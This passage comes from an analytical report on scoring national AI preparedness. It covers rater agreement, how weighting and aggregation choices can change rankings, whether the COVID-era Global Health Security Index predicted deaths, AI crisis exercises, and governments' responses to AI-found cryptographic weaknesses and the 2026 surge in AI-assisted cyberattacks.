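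A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the evaluators agree no more than they would by chance. A four-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference in the linear version, and sixteen times as much in the quadratic version.

In an invented example, two evaluators score ten sub-criteria, and each gives every score from 1 to 5 exactly twice. The average disagreement expected by chance would be 1.6 on the linear version and 4 on the quadratic one.

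| | Identical scores | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| They differ by one point on two items | 8 out of 10 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| They differ by four points on two items | 8 out of 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The evaluators agree on 80 per cent of the items in both cases, so a simple percentage does not show that in the second case one evaluator found a comprehensive policy where the other found nothing. The example also shows why evaluators should choose the version of kappa beforehand, since the quadratic version makes the same scores look more reliable in the first case. For three or more evaluators, the researchers recommend Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure.

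None of the three assessments reports how often scorers agreed. Negele and colleagues gave no scores to compare, and Prabhakar's team has not yet scored a full set of policies. The World Internet Conference says researchers reviewed the evidence behind each judgement, but not how often they disagreed. Scorers should disagree less over yes-or-no facts than over a five-point scale, though some of those facts still require judgement, such as whether a document sets rules "specifically" for AI agents.

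Even modest disagreement between evaluators can exceed the difference between two countries' scores. If one evaluator scores a fifth of equally weighted items one point lower than another does, the country's average score falls by 0.2, so a lead of 0.1 would not be meaningful. Evaluators can also agree and still be wrong, for example if they rely on the same bad translation.

### Two countries with the same average

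To produce a total, Prabhakar and colleagues use a weighted sum over all the sub-criteria:

total = sum of (category weight × criterion weight × sub-criterion weight × score)

Unless an evaluator has a reason to change the weights, each category counts for 20 per cent of the total score, criteria count equally within their category, and sub-criteria count equally within their criterion. The scoring treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the researchers point out that the steps may not be equal. Moving from no policy to a vague one may be worth far less, or far more, than moving from a good policy to an excellent one.

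Each item has little effect on the total because there are so many. Emergency protocols for failed containment make up about 1.3 per cent of the total, since they are one of three sub-criteria in one of five criteria in one of five categories. Innovation is a whole criterion and makes up 4 per cent. A country that went from no emergency protocols to the best possible ones would gain 0.05 points. The three-point gap in legal force between the EU and Singapore would change their totals by at most 0.025 points.

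Category weights have a larger effect. Take two invented countries:

| Category | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 | 4 |
| Effectiveness | 2 | 3 |
| Scope | 3 | 3 |
| Rights | 4 | 3 |
| Innovation | 5 | 3 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **3.2** | **3.2** |

The two totals are identical, though country A has a generous innovation programme and weak safety rules, and country B is adequate at everything. Now suppose that an evaluator cares most about dangerous models and gives safety 40 per cent and the other four categories 15 per cent each:

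A = 0.40 × 2 + 0.15 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 2.9

B = 0.40 × 4 + 0.15 × (3 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 3.4

Country B now leads by half a point, although neither country has changed its policies. If the other categories share the remaining weight equally, the lead passes from A to B once safety counts for more than 20 per cent. Anyone who knew the scores could therefore choose weights that made their preferred country win, then justify those weights afterwards.

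The rubric lets evaluators use their own weights only if they declare and justify them before scoring and also publish the result with the standard weights. This is a sensible way to prevent cheating, but it doesn't establish which weights are right. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which describes a method for analysing large numbers of AI policy documents, suggests that weights can be based on what legislators emphasise as well as on expert judgement. That would make the weights less arbitrary, but legislators' emphasis is a poor guide for transformative AI. Most laws barely cover models in internal use or teams of agents, so these topics would get low weights because governments have neglected them.

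### Averages or the weakest category?

Any average, however weighted, lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. An alternative is to judge a country by its lowest score. A compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores together and takes the fifth root, so low scores pull the result down more than in an ordinary average.

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
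| Average with equal weights | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Average with safety at 40 per cent | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Geometric mean | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Weakest category | 2 | 3 |

An advantage of averages is that they rise when a government improves in any category, whereas a country that went from 2 in all five categories to 5 in four of them would still score 2 under the weakest-category rule. Averages are also less sensitive to scoring mistakes. Suppose a country deserves a 3 in all five categories, and each score has an independent one-in-five chance of being a point too low. The expected drop in the average is only 0.2 points, but there is a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one category would wrongly get a 2, which would reduce the country's overall score to 2 under the weakest-category rule.

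An average also suits things that are each worth having on their own. Good privacy rights are valuable whether or not a country has a strong research programme, so it makes sense to add the two scores together. For the same reason, it would be unreasonable to call a country unprepared for an escaped model because it scored 1 for innovation.

The functions of preparedness often depend on each other, though how much varies with the crisis. In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, far more capabilities were indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios than in biological ones, so an average score would be less misleading for the biological scenarios.

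The best rule is therefore to judge a country by its weakest function, but separately for each kind of crisis and counting only the functions that the crisis requires. Take an invented country with these scores:

| Foresee | Test | Cover in law | Compel | Respond | Absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The country's preparedness depends heavily on the crisis, which its middling average of 2.8 doesn't show. If AI caused sudden job losses, the country would depend mainly on foreseeing and absorbing them, and it is well prepared because it scores at least 4 on both. If a model escaped, the country would need all six functions, and it would be almost helpless because its lowest score is 1.

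Where one arrangement can replace another, the evaluator should score the better of the two. If an ally regularly shared test results that deserved a 4, the country's own score of 2 for testing would no longer limit its overall result. The country would still get a 1 for responding to an escaped model, because nobody could order a company or a cloud provider to act on what the ally had found. Since the overall result depends so much on the lowest score, at least two evaluators should check that score before anyone publishes it.

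This way of scoring also changes what a government would fix first. Raising its emergency response score from 3 to 5 would lift the country's average to 3.2 but leave its score for an escaped model at 1. Giving an official even limited power to compel companies would raise the score for that power from 1 to 2, which would lift the average only to 3.0 but raise the escaped-model score to 2.

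## Whether preparedness scores predict performance

A high preparedness score implies that a country would cope better with transformative AI than one with a low score. Nobody can check that yet, and most scores are based on documents. There is some other evidence. Epidemiologists have compared a similar index with the results of a pandemic, officials have taken part in simulated AI crises, and governments had to deal with two real AI crises in late 2026.

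### The index that ranked America first

In October 2019, just before COVID-19 began to spread, Johns Hopkins University, the Economist Intelligence Unit and an American non-profit published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. It scored 195 countries on how well prepared they were for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both later reported far more COVID-19 deaths per person than New Zealand, which had ranked 35th.

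Early studies suggested that this was more than bad luck for two countries. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on both measures with their reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is a World Health Organization process in which outside experts review a country's health defences. Countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths rather than fewer, with correlations of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. The two measures correlated at 0.82 with each other, which shows that two indexes can agree closely and both fail to predict what happens.

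In the major EU countries and Britain, the correlation between GHS scores and deaths per person changed during the pandemic, according to *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022). It was 0.52 early on and had disappeared by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores went with fewer deaths, as one would expect.

Whether preparedness scores predicted performance also depended on how countries counted deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected the figures in stages and adjusted for national income. In its results, a ratio below 1 means that a 10 per cent higher GHS score was associated with fewer deaths.

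| Death rate 300 days after a country's first case | Ratio | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for missing data | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for missing data and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both corrections, a 10 per cent higher score went with about 10 per cent fewer deaths, but the uncertainty range for this ratio reaches 1.00, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The link was stronger at 100 days (0.84) and stronger still for the JEE's score for detecting outbreaks (0.73).

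Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, compared GHS scores with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. After adjusting for age and income, they found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. This result held with one set of excess-death estimates but not with those of the World Health Organization or The Economist, which draw more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths.

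Reported COVID-19 deaths are misleading because better-prepared countries tend to identify a larger share of their deaths. Suppose two countries have 10 million people each. The better-prepared one has 10,000 deaths and identifies 90 per cent of them, while the other has 20,000 and identifies 30 per cent. The first reports 9,000 deaths and the second 6,000, so the better-prepared country reports 50 per cent more deaths despite having half as many. Age distorts the comparison in the same direction, since high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and COVID-19 killed mostly older people.

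Testing an AI index against reported AI incidents is hard because a government that makes companies report them will record more than one that doesn't. The AGILE index already lowers a country's score for reported incidents. Before comparing countries, a researcher would have to estimate what share of its incidents each country detects.

The corrections improve the GHS Index's record but don't justify its ranking. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* cites estimates from The Economist in which America's excess deaths per person were high but far from the worst, below those of Russia, Mexico, Turkey and India. That is still a poor result for the country the index ranked first. An index can be right on average across nearly 200 countries and still be badly wrong about one. This matters to a prime minister, who usually wants to know about a single country. In July 2026, *Structural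 gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still called the differences between countries "incompletely explained".

### Why an AI index is harder to test

The coronavirus reached nearly every country within months, so epidemiologists could compare many results. An escaped model might test only two or three governments, and the outcome could depend mostly on the one that hosts the developer. The sample is also small. With the eight jurisdictions compared here, a correlation between scores and performance would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With the World Internet Conference's 24 countries, the threshold would be about 0.4.

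AI has no outcome measure equivalent to excess deaths in a pandemic. If a government quietly stops a dangerous release, the visible result is the same as if it had done nothing and been lucky. Health systems also change slowly, so a score from 2019 still described most of them in 2021, whereas an AI preparedness score can be out of date before its compilers publish it.

AI preparedness is in one respect easier to study than pandemic preparedness. Severe pandemics are rare, but AI caused several smaller emergencies in 2026 alone, and each one tested how well some governments could respond.

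### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND has run the largest known series of exercises on advanced AI, called "Day After AGI". Players act as the principals of the US National Security Council, the president's most senior security advisers. Each scenario combines an immediate crisis with a sign that a transformative AI future may be coming (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group must recommend a response. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, or an average of 13 or 14 players a run. The players came from government, research and industry.

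The exercises are mainly useful for finding gaps. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which followed an exercise about AI and biology, proposed capabilities including monitoring the spread of dangerous technology, better early warning of outbreaks, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. All of these would help a government find out what was happening, which suggests that the players had to make decisions with too little information. This also fits the pandemic evidence, in which the detection score had the strongest link with fewer deaths.

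European officials have now tried something similar. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. Officials of that rank might well advise real ministers in a crisis, so there is some chance they will use what they learn.

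Failure in a single crisis exercise is stronger evidence than success. If 15 senior officials can't say who has the power to shut down a data centre, the government almost certainly has a problem. If they handle the crisis smoothly, the scenario may just have been easy, or the organisers may have given them facts that no real minister would have had. Players also know that their decisions won't cost any money or lose an election.

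Repeating an exercise makes its results slightly stronger evidence. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of the same scenario. If each group had an even chance of stumbling at some point by accident, all four would stumble only about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). But that assumes the groups are independent, and the same organisation wrote the scenario for all of them. An exercise is therefore most informative when the government that held it publishes the gap it found, fixes it and runs the scenario again.

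### What happened when AI found weaknesses in encryption

The first real test began in July 2026, when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described new attacks that researchers had found with the model Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another worked against a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in operation.

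According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the NSA and the American testing centre, CAISI, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

| When | What happened | Authority | Evidence |
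|---|---|---|---|
| From summer | Companies reported their progress to the government | Apparently voluntary | The companies confirm that they reported weaknesses; Axios gives the timing |
| October and November | Anthropic, then Google, paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request | Unknown | Unnamed sources; the NSA disputes the reports |
| 2 December | Three US agencies warned of weaknesses in some encryption now in use | Advice | Official statement |
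| 3 December | America's standards agency urged a faster move to new encryption, and Britain confirmed the discovery | Advice | Official statements |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings | Their own decision | Joint statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much stricter rules | Unclear | Two unnamed sources |

In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) quote the American agencies as saying that the discovery affects "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but poses no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) add in a joint statement that they found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the findings don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies have withheld their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders can't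 calculate how quickly the government reacted to the first report.

The pause is less certain. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, cites two people who said that all three companies had stopped at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reports a request but found it unclear whether every company complied. The companies' statement announces no pause. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the government was right to decide how such research is done. His comment makes some kind of request more believable but doesn't prove there was one.

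In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the methods the NSA told its users to abandon that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. No agency had confirmed this by 7 December, when Soghoian (2026) last updated *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

If the reports of a pause are right, the United States stopped a line of research at three of the world's leading AI companies without any published law or order. An assessor who read only statutes would have concluded that the government couldn't do this. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". The companies probably knew that refusing could have consequences, because in June Anthropic had declined to pause a release and the government then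 used export controls against it.

This kind of power has drawbacks. The proposed rules include security clearances for researchers and a "first look" for the NSA at important findings, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. A company can't easily challenge a request that has no stated legal basis, and a future company might refuse. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so unlike a civilian agency, it has a reason to keep a weakness secret.

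The pause may also have been a mistake. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, a complete halt would use up almost two-thirds of the lead in this area. The case for pausing is that China can't steal and use research that nobody has done. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared such a theft. Which side is right depends on how close Chinese laboratories are to the same result, and that isn't clear from the public evidence.

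The public warning went less well than the private work. NIST (2026), the standards agency, published a short statement a day after the other agencies, expressing confidence in the post-quantum standards but naming no vulnerable algorithm. Soghoian points out that this assurance seems to concern research Anthropic had already published, not the secret findings. Investors and engineers had to guess, and Reuters reported a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes officials and companies coordinating their messages on 5 December, after a week of conflicting warnings. The government had known for months that it might have to make this announcement, so it had time to agree on what each agency would say.

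Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed the discovery to journalists the day after the American warning, calling it "new" and "valid". The NCSC kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems, and Whitehouse said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Britain therefore benefited from an old alliance and from years of work on moving to post-quantum protection, and few AI indexes would count either. But it referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, and its early knowledge depended on another government's willingness to share.

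### The autumn rise in cyberattacks

Governments had plenty of warning of the second test. In June 2026, officials from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said in a joint statement that the timeline for AI-powered attacks "is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). On 27 August, more than 100 companies gave a similar warning in an open letter (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

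The attacks increased within weeks. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is a rise from fewer than 7 a day to about 52. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

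The June forecast came true in about three months, so foresight worked. It's much harder to say whether the warnings did any good. Officials mostly responded with advice, which needs no special legal authority and doesn't require anyone to act. The FBI's public warning came about two months after the earliest campaigns it described, though the bureau may have told likely targets sooner. It's also impossible to count the attacks that failed because a hospital had updated its software in July.

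The Japanese figures need the same caution as the early COVID-19 figures. Japan requires organisations to report serious data breaches, so it can detect a surge that another country might miss. People suspect AI played a role in many of the 830 cases, but investigators have not established its role in each one. The rise is evidence of both a serious problem and a working reporting system.

The NCSC said the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary resilience is the best preparation for AI. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. If the agency is right, a country's record on replacing old computers may have predicted its performance that autumn better than anything in its AI strategy. The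 attacks are weaker evidence of how a country would handle a novel attack, for which no good practice exists yet.

### Which evidence should count most?

Evidence of preparedness is persuasive if an unprepared country would struggle to produce it. Suppose an assessor thinks a country has an even chance of being prepared for a particular kind of crisis, then looks for four pieces of evidence. The percentages in the first two columns are invented, but their order reflects the cases above.

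| Evidence | Prepared countries that have it | Unprepared countries that have it | Chance of being prepared if found | Chance if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written rule | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Funded, skilled staff | 85% | 35% | 71% | 19% |
| An exercise that led to a published fix | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Successful past use of a power | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

If an assessor finds a written rule, the chance that the country is prepared is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58 per cent. Finding one hardly changes the assessor's estimate, because most unprepared countries have one too. A missing rule matters far more, since a prepared country would rarely lack one. By contrast, past use is the best single sign that a government can act, but its absence proves little, because many capable governments have never had occasion to act.

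Assessors should therefore give the most weight to past use of a power, provided it was the kind of power being assessed. The European Commission's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic show that it can demand information, but they provide little evidence of whether it could block a release within a week. Past success also becomes weaker evidence as the people responsible leave and the technology changes. If a power has never been used, the next best evidence is an exercise followed by documented fixes, and after that, having the staff needed to use the power.

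Secret or informal action is the hardest to weigh. The NSA's reported pause would be among the strongest evidence of a government restraining frontier AI if it could be confirmed. An assessor could score it as a range, like other unpublished evidence, and state which sources support each end. Even if the pause received full credit, it wouldn't make up for the lack of a written power.

Governments can build a performance record without waiting for a catastrophe. A regulator can use its powers on a minor breach, time each step from the first report to the company's compliance, and publish the result. This would give the next assessor better evidence than the text of the law.
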